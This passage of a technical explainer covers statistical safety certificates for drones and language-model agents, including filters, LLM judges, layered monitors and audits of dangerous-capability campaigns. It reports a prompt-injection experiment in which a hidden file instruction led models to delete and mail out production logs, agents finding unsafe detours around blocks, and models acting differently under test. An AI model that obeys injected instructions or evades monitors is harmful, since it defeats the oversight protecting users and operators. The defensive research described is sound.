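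On hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 randomised tests and the four-legged robot in all 10. These results are encouraging, but alone they show only that the failure rates are at most 7.2% and 26%, respectively, with 95% confidence.

The 99% certificate applies to the simulator with added errors. It plausibly transfers to the real robots, but this has not been proven. One weakness is that the gap covers single steps from randomly chosen states, while a controller may steer the robot to states where the model is much less accurate. Even if each step had only a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, the union bound on the chance of exceeding it at least once in a 200-step run would be 100%.

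The simulated errors may also behave differently from real ones of the same size. The simulator draws a new error in a random direction at each step, so the errors partly cancel out. A robot with a worn wheel could drift the same way at every step and end up much farther off course, even if no single error exceeds the gap.

Engineers could avoid both problems by treating whole hardware runs as scenarios, but they would then need hundreds of runs for each controller. Akella and colleagues can instead use one set of measurements to help assess many controllers. They tried at least ten sets of controllers on each system before finding one that passed, which further weakens the stated confidence because each attempt gave an unsafe controller another chance to pass.

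### A policy that changes its own conditions

A policy always affects what happens during an episode, but this isn't a problem if the scenario w consists only of outside influences, such as the wind, because f(θ, w) already includes the drone's response to them. The certificate can fail if the policy changes the distribution of w.

Suppose people also use the drone's corridor, and someone stepped into the drone's path on 1% of the recorded flights. The new policy keeps the required distance in half of these cases, so its risk on the recorded distribution is 0.5%. But it also slows down noticeably around people, so they stop waiting for it to pass. If someone now steps into its path on 10% of flights, the risk rises to 5%. The original certificate still holds for the old conditions, but it doesn't bound the risk under the new ones.

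One remedy is to include people's reactions in the simulator. A scenario then describes the people in the corridor and how each would respond to any behaviour by the drone, and f computes the outcome under a given policy. The distribution of scenarios no longer depends on θ, so the theory applies again, provided the model of people's reactions is correct.

The engineer could instead deploy the policy on a small scale, wait for people to adjust, and run a held-out test under the new conditions. If the engineer retrains the policy, people may adjust again, so the new version needs its own test. The formulas for shifted distributions can help if the engineer is able to limit the size of the reaction. In the example, no event becomes more than ten times as likely, so the bound of M times the certified risk gives the correct 5%.

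### Using the same data again

Reusing data can invalidate a certificate even if the scenarios are i.i.d. Suppose an engineer compares r finished policies on the same fresh winds and deploys the best one. By the union bound, replacing δ with δ/r for each policy corrects for this selection, as it does for any list of candidates fixed in advance. With ten policies, bounding the risk at 1% with 95% confidence requires 528 runs without a violation, instead of the 299 needed for a single policy.

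An engineer who instead changes the policy after each failed test needs fresh winds every time and also needs to correct for the repeated attempts. A policy with a risk just above 1% has an almost 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 clean runs. If the engineer tests 20 such policies, each on fresh winds, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

An engineer who doesn't know how many attempts there will be can give attempt j an error probability of δ/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many attempts there are. With δ = 5%, the first attempt needs 368 clean runs and the tenth needs 766.

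Repeated testing of a single policy has the same problem. If an engineer recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every flight, the bound will eventually fall below the true risk by chance. If the engineer stops testing then, the certificate is false. Fixing the number of flights in advance avoids this, as does dividing δ among a planned series of checks.

The engineer may also want to certify a property that played no part in the design. Carè and colleagues show how to do this with the original scenarios. The usual bound applies, with k equal to the number of scenarios needed to rebuild the design plus the number of other scenarios in which the design fails the new requirement.

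Their proof adds to the decision a counter of the scenarios that fail the new requirement. An additional scenario leaves both the design and the counter unchanged if it meets the old and new requirements, and changes at least one of them otherwise. The existing theorem requires this stability, so it applies to the design and counter together.

One example is a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion, designed using 2,000 sampled versions of the aircraft. The controller minimised an upper limit on a cost that combines deviations from steady flight with control effort. The limit was 12.04, and four scenarios determined the design, so the probability that a new version of the aircraft would break the design constraint was at most 1.53%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁷. For a limit 20% lower, 9.63, there were 71 scenarios in which the design failed a condition that guarantees the lower cost, so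 k was at most 75 and the bound was 6.94%.

Engineers can also use the method to optimise a simple substitute and then certify the design against the requirement they care about. Carè and colleagues wanted an inverted-pendulum controller that settles quickly without oscillating too much, which is hard to optimise directly. They optimised a simpler measure and then checked the original requirement in 2,000 scenarios. With k = 199, the bound on the risk was about 14%. Allowing the pendulum roughly 75% more time to settle reduced k to 14 and the bound to 2.2%.

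In *Post-Design Verification in the Scenario Approach*, Carè, Campi and Garatti also suggest using this method to assess how badly an unlikely attack by a hacker could affect a finished design. The bound would then cover the share of scenarios in which a specified attack succeeds, but not how often attacks occur.

The union bound also gives a joint confidence level for several bounds. Carè and colleagues bounded the probability of exceeding each of 100 cost levels, using δ = 10⁻⁷ for each, so all 100 bounds hold together with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵.

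The engineer must choose the questions, or at least a list of possible ones, before looking at the scenarios. Otherwise, the engineer could define a failure as any wind not among the 2,000 on record. No recorded wind would fail, so k would not increase, but practically every future wind would fail.

### The cost of certifying rare harm

If the risk of a violation is 1% per use, at least one violation in 100 independent uses is more likely than not. To keep the chance of any violation in those 100 uses to 1%, the engineer needs a risk of about 0.01% per use, which takes 29,956 scenarios without a violation to show at 95% confidence. If a fleet makes a million flights a year and the operator can accept an average of one violation a year, the risk per flight must be at most 10⁻⁶.

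Certifying a risk of 10⁻⁶ for a fixed policy takes about 3 million violation-free scenarios at 95% confidence, or 13.8 million at δ = 10⁻⁶. At one flight per minute, a single drone would need more than five years to fly 3 million flights. If the same scenarios are also used to tune ten gains, the convex theorem requires about 29.5 million of them at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 11.5 million for a policy fixed in advance.

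A better formula cannot avoid this cost. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, prove that no method based on fewer than

ln(1/(2δ)) / (2ν)

i.i.d. samples can reliably distinguish a violation rate of ν from zero with an error probability of at most δ. For ν = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 5%, this is about 1.15 million samples.

The proof compares a flawless policy with one that fails at rate ν. With so few samples, the second policy produces no failures with probability greater than 2δ, in which case its data look exactly like the flawless policy's. Any method that reliably accepts the flawless policy will therefore accept the failing one too often. Birbil and Chi use a rough inequality to get a simple formula. The exact calculation gives about 2.94 million samples, so the formula for clean runs is already close to the best possible.

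They conclude that the only way to use fewer samples is to guide the sampling towards violations, and their own method avoids sampling by using the known structure of the system. As an example of guided sampling, suppose the engineer knows that the drone can fail only in storms, which make up 1% of deployment. Then 29,956 storm flights without a failure certify a risk of at most 0.01% in storms, and therefore an overall risk of at most 10⁻⁶. Certifying the same bound with ordinary flights would take about 3 million. But if the engineer is wrong and the drone also fails on one calm day in 100,000, the storm flights would never reveal it, and the overall risk would be about ten times the certified bound.

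Birbil and Chi's method applies to systems that make a linear forecast and then solve a linear optimisation problem, such as scheduling power plants under an emissions limit. They assume that the forecast's inputs have Gaussian errors with a known spread. The violation rate for a decision then depends only on its distance from the violation boundary, measured in standard deviations, and they can calculate the rate by solving one optimisation problem. At a distance of 4.75 standard deviations, the rate is about 10⁻⁶. If the errors had the same standard deviation but followed a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, the rate at that distance would be about 180 times higher.

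## Can a scenario certificate be built for a language-model agent?

The scenario theorems make no assumptions about the system that produces an episode, so they can apply to a language-model agent as well as to a drone. In such an agent, a language model chooses actions in addition to writing text. For example, a customer-service agent receives a refund request, calls a tool to look up the order, reads the result and decides whether to call another tool to issue the refund. An episode lasts from the request to the end of the task and may include dozens of these steps.

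### From winds to tasks

A scenario w is one task plus everything else outside the developer's control that affects the outcome, including the customer's messages, the databases and web pages the agent reads, and a random seed. The seed matters because a language model usually draws each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same request can lead to different actions. The constraint is that the agent takes no forbidden action during the episode. The decision θ is whatever the developer tuned on the sampled tasks, such as a filter's threshold, a written instruction or the model's weights.

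If the agent will repeat the same task many times, the developer can instead treat each task as a scenario and run the agent on it with many seeds. Schnitzer and colleagues' method for robots then bounds the share of tasks on which the agent fails too often.

Someone also has to define the forbidden actions precisely. It is easy to check a log for refunds above $100 without a manager's approval, but much harder to check it for disclosures of confidential information. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. On one benchmark, only 25–34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

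As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a scenario or Pick-to-Learn certificate for a tool-using language-model agent. The closest work, *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026), studies a filter that blocks malicious requests to a language model. The filter converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses a linear rule to separate malicious embeddings from harmless ones. Each sampled request is a scenario, and finding the rule means solving a convex program, so the 2008 theorem applies.

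Zhu and Han state the theorem but don't report a numerical risk bound. For embeddings of 1,000 numbers, certifying a risk of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence would take about 110,000 requests.

### A filter with one threshold

The theory works best if the developer leaves the agent unchanged and tunes only one number. Suppose a filter scores each proposed action from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous) before it takes effect. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the filter blocks the action and ends the episode. The developer has logs of 2,000 independent episodes, run without the filter in a safe test environment on tasks from the deployment distribution. The developer wants the highest τ that would have stopped every violation in these logs, because a higher threshold interrupts fewer harmless tasks.

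For a logged episode with a violation, let g be the highest score up to and including the first forbidden action. The filter would have stopped the violation if τ is at most g. For an episode without a violation, set g = 1. The program is

maximise τ subject to τ ≤ g_i for i = 1, …, 2,000.

Suppose 40 episodes contain a violation and the lowest g among them is 0.62. Then that one episode sets τ = 0.62. The program is convex and has one variable, no matter how complicated the agent and the scoring model are. With d = 1, the 2008 theorem reduces to the formula for clean runs, which bounds the risk at 0.35% with 99.9% confidence. Using the logs to choose the threshold therefore does not weaken the bound.

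A risk of 0.35% allows about 35 violations in 10,000 episodes. Without the filter, there would be about 200 if the logs are typical. The filter will probably perform much better than its certificate guarantees, because the average risk over all the logs the developer might have drawn is at most 1/2,001, or about five violations in 10,000 episodes. Certifying a risk of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take 69,075 logged episodes.

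The calculation is valid only if a block ends the episode. If the agent could continue, it might try another forbidden action that doesn't appear in the logs. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that handle customer transactions, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents had found other unsafe routes. The review rates this evidence as weak because it comes from a single study, but to certify a filter that lets the agent continue, the developer still has to rerun the tasks with the filter in place.

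The developer must also keep the 2,000 episodes out of the scoring model's training data. Otherwise the episodes would influence many numbers instead of one, and the bound for d = 1 would no longer apply.

The resulting threshold may be too strict to be useful. If one logged violation has a g of only 0.05, τ falls to 0.05 and the filter may end almost every episode. A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance to ignore the violation with the lowest g, but this raises the bound to 0.46%. The post-design method of Carè and colleagues can also bound how often the filter interrupts harmless tasks. If the filter would have interrupted 100 of the logged episodes unnecessarily, k is at most 101, and the bound on unnecessary interruptions is about 7.4% with 99.9% confidence.

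### Tuning instructions or weights

Some filter models return only a verdict, with no score to compare with a threshold. The developer can instead tune the system prompt, the written instruction that tells the model what to block. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) offers two ways to do this while limiting the share of attacks that the filter misses.

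Their simpler method creates a fixed list of prompts from training data, tests each on separate examples, and keeps those with a low enough upper bound on the missed-attack rate. From these, it picks the prompt that lets through the most harmless requests. The bounds include the usual correction for testing several candidates. With 20 prompts and 99% confidence, a prompt has to catch all of 149 test attacks to be certified at a missed-attack rate of at most 5%, compared with 90 for a single prompt.

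The other method improves prompts in response to test results, which would normally require fresh test data for every attempt. It avoids this by limiting the information the search receives about the test attacks. If a prompt does well enough on the training attacks, the program checks it on the test attacks. If the training and test results agree, the search receives only confirmation that the check succeeded. If they disagree, the search receives a rounded result and uses up part of a fixed budget, and it stops when the budget runs out. On four datasets, both methods chose prompts that stayed within the permitted missed-attack rate on held-out tests.

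An agent that has itself been fine-tuned is much harder to certify from its training data. With a billion weights, a bound based on d would need about 100 billion episodes to certify a risk of 1%. The developer can still test the agent on held-out episodes. If 6,905 of them pass without a violation, the risk is at most 0.1% with 99.9% confidence. Without a held-out test, the bound has to use a measure of complexity other than the number of weights.

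For Pick-to-Learn, that measure is the number of training tasks needed to rebuild the agent. *Sample Compression Unleashed* used the loop to fine-tune DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. The loop needed about 0.8% of the training data. The resulting model misclassified 5.6% of new reviews, compared with 4.2% after ordinary training. The upper bound on its error rate was 13.9% at 99% confidence. This bound comes from the paper's own formula, which, like the scenario formula, does not depend on the number of weights.

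Sorting reviews is much simpler than using tools, but the same loop could in principle train an agent. If the loop needed 20 of 2,000 tasks, the scenario formula would bound the risk at 2.2% with 99.9% confidence. The main difficulty is again the computing time for repeated training and testing.

PAC-Bayes bounds can instead use the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, tried this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a relatively small set of added weights. Even after compression, describing these weights took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on their largest dataset. With about 300,000 examples, the bound on the error rate was 100%. They obtained useful bounds only by training far fewer parameters.

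### Changing tasks and determined attackers

The tasks that people give an agent can change quickly as customers discover new uses for it and the company adds tools and changes its rules. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking before each plan runs whether the situation falls within an approved range of conditions. A scenario certificate can then cover the tasks that pass this check, provided the developer used the same check to select the logged tasks. The mix of tasks within the approved range may still change, so the developer needs either fresh samples from time to time or a known limit on the shift. Even if the tasks are the same, test results may not hold in deployment if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

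Attackers create a more serious problem because they look for cases where the filter fails. They can contact the agent directly or hide instructions in a web page it will read. A risk of 0.3% for randomly chosen tasks puts no limit on the success rate of a carefully chosen attack. Even an attacker with no special insight can try many variants of an attack. If each has an independent 0.3% chance of getting through, at least one of 1,000 succeeds with 95% probability.

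Zhu and Han propose deploying a filter, collecting the requests that attackers write in response, fitting a new filter to them, and repeating. In each round, the scenario theorem bounds the new filter's risk on requests provoked by the previous filter. The bound applies to requests provoked by the new filter only once both the filter and the attacks barely change between rounds. They prove that the process reaches this point if attackers react weakly enough to changes in the filter and some technical conditions hold.

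They also report that it settled down in a simulation. But their published formula for the attacks moves malicious requests further onto the blocked side of the boundary, which makes them easier to catch. The example is therefore weak evidence about attackers who try to get past the filter.

The developer could instead sample attackers, where each scenario is a person or program that studies the finished filter and has a fixed number of attempts to get past it. A violation would occur if any attempt succeeded. As with the people in the drone's corridor, the distribution of scenarios would then not depend on the decision. But recorded attacks on an old filter can't show how the attackers would respond to a new one, so the developer would have to have the attackers try again. The certificate would also cover only attackers drawn from the same population, and a more skilled group could have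 a much higher success rate.

### Context, memory and model updates

Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard independence assumptions fail for agents, because each step depends on earlier ones and the same instructions can produce different plans. A certificate for whole episodes avoids both problems. It allows any dependence between the steps of an episode, and the random seed accounts for the different plans.

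Bounding the risk of each step and then adding the bounds is also wasteful. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses conformal methods to calibrate a filter. It divides the permitted risk by the number of steps when it treats steps separately, but not when it treats whole episodes as the data. Treating steps separately in a 50-step episode with a total permitted risk of 1% would limit the risk per step to 0.02%.

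Some bounds do use dependent steps as data. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token, a word or part of a word, as a data point. Earlier bounds counted whole documents and were informative only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote poor text. The newer method uses martingales, a mathematical tool for sequences in which each step depends on the past. Martingale bounds compare each outcome with its expected value given what came before it, so they can make good use of long sequences. However, a small average error in the contexts that have already occurred does not by itself bound the risk in a new episode.

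Memory that persists across episodes is a bigger obstacle. If an agent stores notes after each task, one misleading note can cause violations in many later episodes, so the episodes are no longer independent. The developer can erase the memory between tasks or treat all the episodes between two memory resets as one scenario, but the second option leaves far fewer scenarios.

A model update invalidates the filter's certificate, because the logs record what the old model did. Bensalem and colleagues likewise require fresh runs to re-estimate every probability after an update. The developer can reuse the same 2,000 tasks, running the new model on them and choosing a new threshold, if nobody used the tasks or their results to develop that model. With 52 updates a year and δ = 0.1% for each, the probability that at least one certificate is false is at most 5.2%. For 99.9% confidence that all 52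 are valid, each bound rises from 0.35% to 0.54%. These figures still assume that the tasks remain typical of deployment throughout the year.

### When a judge decides what counts as a violation

People can't read every log, so developers often use another language model, called a judge, to look for violations. The filter's certificate then covers only the violations that the judge can detect. Let μ be the probability that an episode contains a violation that the judge misses. Any violation that gets past the filter is either one that the judge would have flagged or one that it would have missed, so

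true risk ≤ ε + μ.

False alarms do not increase this bound. They can only lower the threshold, which makes the filter stricter than necessary.

Suppose the judge flags a violation in a share q of episodes and misses something in a share m of the episodes that contain violations. Then μ is at most qm/(1 − m). In the filter example, the judge flagged 40 of 2,000 episodes, so q is below 3% with more than 99% confidence. If the judge also finds every violation in 100 other episodes known to contain them, m is at most 3% with 95% confidence. Then μ is at most 0.09%, which raises the bound on the true risk from 0.35% to 0.44%. The confidence falls from 99.9% to about 94%, mostly because the estimate of m uses only 100 episodes.

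Those 100 episodes have to be representative of all violations, including the ones that are hard to spot. The developer can't use the judge to find them, because the sample would then exclude the violations the judge misses. If 2% of episodes contain a violation, people would have to read about 5,000 random episodes to find 100. Labeling the original 2,000 logs by hand would take less work, so a judge saves work only if the developer can use it for many certificates.

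Lamb and colleagues directly certify judges, which are models that decide whether a language model's response to a prompt is safe. The certificate bounds the probability of a wrong decision. They start with existing judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tune as little as one number per layer. After rounding these numbers, they can describe the changes to an 8-billion-parameter model in 80 bits if all layers share a scale, compared with 576 bits if each layer has its own.

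On the largest dataset, the bounds on the error rate were between 16.9% and 22.6% with 95% confidence, depending on the judge. The measured error rates were only slightly lower, at 16.2–21.3%, but restricting the training raised these rates by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with standard LoRA. On a dataset with only 792 examples, the bounds were 36–40%. The method avoids setting data aside for testing, but a held-out test gave tighter bounds on the two smallest datasets once it used about 10% of the data.

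These bounds are informative about the judges but far too high for the filter example. Even if each episode contained only one response and came from the same distribution as the dataset, using 16.9% for μ would raise the bound on the true risk to 17.2%. The overall error rate is also a poor measure of missed violations when violations are rare. If 2% of episodes contain a violation, a judge that never flags anything has an error rate of 2%. Jawad and colleagues' missed-attack rate is closer to what the developer needs, because it counts errors only among malicious inputs.

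Lamb and colleagues' certificates also require the monitored model, its settings and the distribution of prompts to stay the same. After an update, the agent may commit violations that the judge is worse at recognising. The developer then has to measure the judge's miss rate again, even though reusing the judge would save the most work after an update.

### Combining several layers

If the filter and the judge use the same language model, they may miss the same violations, so multiplying their miss rates can greatly understate the risk. The bound ε + μ avoids this mistake because it doesn't assume that their errors are independent.

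Bensalem and colleagues discuss shared failures as part of a wider argument for protecting agents with three layers of checks. The first checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules before the agent acts. The second checks whether conditions are within the approved range, and the third monitors the agent's behavior as it acts, such as a robot's speed and distance from people. They argue that no single check can replace all three, because the necessary information becomes available at different times.

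The system counts as safe here only if all three layers succeed. If they succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the system is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, whether or not their failures are related. Three layers that each succeed 99% of the time therefore make the system safe at least 97% of the time.

A second formula in the paper is meant to improve this by adding the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. The formula is incorrect if all three can fail at once. Suppose a flaw in a shared language model makes all three layers fail in the same 1% of episodes, and they never fail otherwise. The formula then gives a lower bound of 100%, although the system is safe in only 99% of episodes.

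A scenario certificate for complete episodes avoids having to combine separate bounds for each layer. Suppose the developer fixes all three layers in advance and none of them fails in 2,000 episodes. Bounding each layer's failure probability separately and adding the results gives an upper bound of 1.03% with 99.7% confidence. Treating each complete episode as one scenario gives an upper bound of 0.35% with 99.9% confidence, and the data already include any connection between the layers' failures. Separate estimates are still useful for finding which layer needs improvement, or when the developer can test the layers individually but can't run enough complete episodes.

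## What do other statistical certificates for agents bound?

A scenario certificate for complete episodes no longer holds when the model or the mix of tasks changes. It also bounds the risk of a single episode, but not how the risk grows if the agent keeps trying. Two papers from October 2026 address these problems, and both replace some of the testing with assumptions about how the agent's environment works.

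### Certifying the interface instead of the model

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) bounds the probability of irreversible harm for every agent that obeys a given filter. The filter is a fixed list of the tool calls an agent may make in each situation, not a threshold on action scores. The logs only have to show how the surrounding software responds to each call, and the bound still holds if the language model is replaced.

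A few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, describe the agent's situation. In a simulated file system, they are whether the agent is in the protected directory, has permission to write, has confirmation for the change, and has issued a destructive call. Their values together form the state. In any state the agent may halt, which hands the task to a person and counts as safe.

For each combination of state and tool call, the developer lists the states that could come next and counts how often each one did in the logs. The true probabilities may differ from these frequencies, so the method considers all probabilities within a distance β of them:

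β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2) · R / δ ) ).

Here n is the number of logged outcomes for that combination, m is the number of possible next states, and R is the number of combinations. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and observed probabilities. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probabilities are within these limits for all R combinations at once. For n = 4,000, m = 2, R = 100 and δ = 5%, β is 0.064, so each of the two probabilities can differ from its observed frequency by up to 3.2 percentage points.

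The agent that produced the logs chose its actions in response to earlier outcomes, which could bias the counts, for example if it stopped using a call as soon as the call failed. Baheri and Wei avoid this by fixing n before looking at the logs and using only the first n outcomes. If the logs contain fewer than n outcomes, the method allows any probabilities for the listed states.

Now let V_j(s) be the bound on the probability of harm within j more calls, starting from state s. V_0(s) is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 otherwise. The bound for j calls follows from the bound for j − 1:

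V_j(s) = max_a max_q Σ q(s′) · V_{j−1}(s′),

where a is any call the filter permits in state s, q is any set of probabilities within the limits, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. V stays at 1 after harm and at 0 after a halt.

At every step, the formula uses the most dangerous permitted call and the most dangerous probabilities consistent with the logs. With confidence 1 − δ, V_T(s₀) therefore bounds the risk of an episode of T calls from the starting state s₀ for every agent that obeys the filter, including one that chooses at random or bases its choices on the whole transcript. The developer can switch to a new model without recalculating the bound. The bound also holds if customers' requests change or an attacker plants hidden instructions, as long as these affect only the agent's choices and not how the tools respond.

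The margins accumulate over an episode. Suppose a call caused harm in 1% of its 4,000 logged uses. The calculation must then allow for a harm rate of 4.2%. If the agent can repeat the call ten times, the bound is 35%, compared with about 10% at the observed rate, so the filter will often have to forbid such a call. To build a filter, a program starts by permitting every call, then removes calls, preferably ones that a reference agent rarely needs for the task, until V_T falls below a chosen threshold. It can use the same logs because the limits on the probabilities hold whichever calls the filter permits.

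### A grid, a file system and seven agents

Baheri and Wei checked the bound on a 7 × 7 grid, where an agent has to travel between opposite corners without entering the nine cells in the middle. Each move has a 16% chance of slipping. They had set the probabilities themselves, so they could calculate the exact risk for the worst agent that obeys the filter. Using 12,000 logged episodes, they certified a risk of at most 7.2% over 16 moves with 95% confidence, and the exact risk was 0.9%. They then built filters from 100 new datasets of 12,000 episodes and 100 of 2,500, and the bound held every time. However, discarding all but the first n outcomes made the filter forbid about half of the available moves, compared with a quarter when they used all the data.

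In the file system, the task is to change a production file after getting confirmation. An agent causes harm if it gives itself access to the production directory before confirmation and then writes or deletes there, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then calls the send tool. The 4,000 logged episodes came from a competent agent that never did either, so a filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact certified zero risk and permitted everything. With this filter, an adversarial agent caused harm every time.

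Baheri and Wei's filter used worst-case assumptions for calls missing from the logs. It forbade four of the 96 combinations of state and call, which reduced the adversary's success rate from 100% to zero. Forbidding every combination with fewer than ten logged uses was equally safe but ruled out 77 combinations.

They then put seven agents behind this filter without refitting it: the scripted agent that had produced the logs, and three Qwen2.5 language models at two randomness settings each. Each agent ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across agents. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, which bounds the risk at 2% for each agent and at 0.29% for their average, with 95% confidence.

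Without the filter, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes at the less random setting. The filter blocked the deletions without changing the model's task completion rate of 55.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the system prompted it to retry after each blocked call and it then obtained the confirmation it had skipped.

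These models are much weaker than current agents, and they had only five tools. The theorem doesn't depend on the agent's ability, but its assumptions are harder to satisfy for an agent with more powerful tools. The developer has to list every possible outcome of each call, because leaving one out invalidates the bound. Including extra outcomes only loosens it. Listing the outcomes is manageable for a call that deletes a file, but harder for a call that runs any program the agent writes, since the program could do almost anything.

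The predicates must also capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. Suppose a deletion is dangerous only after an earlier change that no predicate records. The logs then mix safe and dangerous deletions, and an agent that always makes the change first faces a higher risk than the logged average. Baheri and Wei looked for such effects by testing whether the previous state helps predict the next one. They found none in either environment, and the test did detect a problem when they removed the confirmation predicate. But passing the test doesn't prove the predicates are complete.

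If the history can shift the probabilities by a distance of at most η, the bound rises by at most Tη/2. The largest difference the test measured in the file system was 0.08. Chance alone could explain this difference, but allowing for a real effect of that size could add 40 percentage points to the bound over ten calls.

Finally, the tools must respond in deployment as they did in the logs, whichever agent calls them. If attackers start forging confirmations, for example, the frequencies in the logs no longer apply.

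### What a record of failures says about many attempts

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tries again after failing. The violation here is completing a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. Complete successes are rare, so evaluators often divide the task into milestones, set up the situation at the start of each, and run the agent from there a few times. If all these runs fail, the record is a "clean sheet". The paper examines what a clean sheet implies about a campaign of B attempts, where each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.

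The probability that an agent completes a task with k milestones depends on how much progress a failure erases. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it has to pass all k milestones in a row. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt. If each milestone has the same small success probability p, the probability of completing the task in B attempts is about B·p^k under full reset and (Bp)^k/k! under full retention. For a task with four milestones, doubling the number of attempts therefore doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by 16 under full retention.

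Their main example uses a published evaluation from 2024, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. The target is a completion probability of at most 1% with 97.5% confidence. If the true success probabilities are p₁ to p₄, the chance of 40 failures is

(1 − p₁)¹⁰ (1 − p₂)¹⁰ (1 − p₃)¹⁰ (1 − p₄)¹⁰.

The calculation rules out all values that make this chance less than 2.5%. Among the remaining values, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest, at about 0.006%, when all four equal 8.8%.

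Under full reset, the agent needs four successes in a row, and in B attempts such a run can start at B − 3 points. By the union bound, the completion probability is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. Under full retention, any four successes are enough. With p = 8.8%, the probability of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record supports a 1% limit for only ten attempts.

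The gap widens quickly as the campaign grows. For 100 attempts, the record gives an upper bound on the risk of about 0.6% under full reset, but 98% under full retention. More testing also helps much less if the agent keeps its progress. Increasing the failed runs per milestone from 10 to 20 raises the supported number of attempts from 169 to 2,427 under full reset, but only from 10 to 19 under full retention.

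Many real tasks are in between, with checkpoints that save progress at some milestones. Suppose p is 1% and a checkpoint separates one milestone from a stretch of three. The single milestone takes 100 attempts on average, while the stretch takes about a million. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the single milestone but has about a 1% chance of completing the stretch. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the target risk is very low, the most efficient audit divides nearly all its runs equally among the milestones in the stretches the agent is unlikely to complete.

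All these bounds assume that, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared starting point. The audit doesn't test this assumption, which fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or if its own work leaves it better placed than the evaluators' preparation did. The bounds also assume that the agent has no route to the goal that avoids the milestones.

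A shared cause can break the assumption even if the average success rates are correct. Suppose 1% of target computers have a flaw that makes every attempt succeed, and attempts on all other computers fail. Tests on randomly chosen computers would show a 1% success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones and two attempts, the model would give a completion probability of 0.01%, but the true probability is 1%.

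Treating each whole campaign as one scenario would avoid this assumption and the need to know what a failure erases. But bounding the risk at 1% with 97.5% confidence would then take 368 independent campaigns without a completion, which at 169 attempts each is about 62,000 attempts instead of 40.

### Tool errors, learned behavior and single prompts

Some methods estimate the risk while the agent runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability that a particular sequence of actions breaks a policy, such as a ban on sending confidential data to outsiders. The randomness comes from errors in tools and classifiers. The developer measures how often each fails and writes rules for how each tool passes on sensitive data.

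Suppose file A is sensitive with probability 90%, a redaction tool fails 10% of the time, and file B is sensitive with probability 20%. The agent redacts A, merges it with B and tries to send the result. If these events were independent, the merged file would be sensitive with probability 27.2%. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not, which raises the probability to 30%. The method uses the worst case because failures may be connected. For example, a tool that misses a name in one file will probably miss it in the next.

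Computing the worst case exactly is too slow for long sequences, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average on two agent benchmarks. They generated the error rates in those tests at random, so the results are weak evidence of how often real agents leak data. The method also assumes that attackers can't influence the tools' errors. The bound can become useless for long sequences. For example, merging 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive gives a worst-case risk of 100%.

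*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses predicates, as Baheri and Wei do, but models the agent's behavior together with its environment. It estimates how often each state follows another from recorded runs. A monitor then predicts the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability is too low. A theorem bounds the prediction error if there are enough runs. The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by missing predicates, and a new model would need new runs.

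Wang and colleagues would have needed between 530 and 100,000 runs for their simulated household tasks to keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They used 30 per task, so their experiments show how useful the monitor is but don't certify it. Prompting the agent to reconsider whenever the monitor predicted a less than 90% chance of staying safe reduced unsafe runs from 40.6% to 14.1% and completed tasks from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%.

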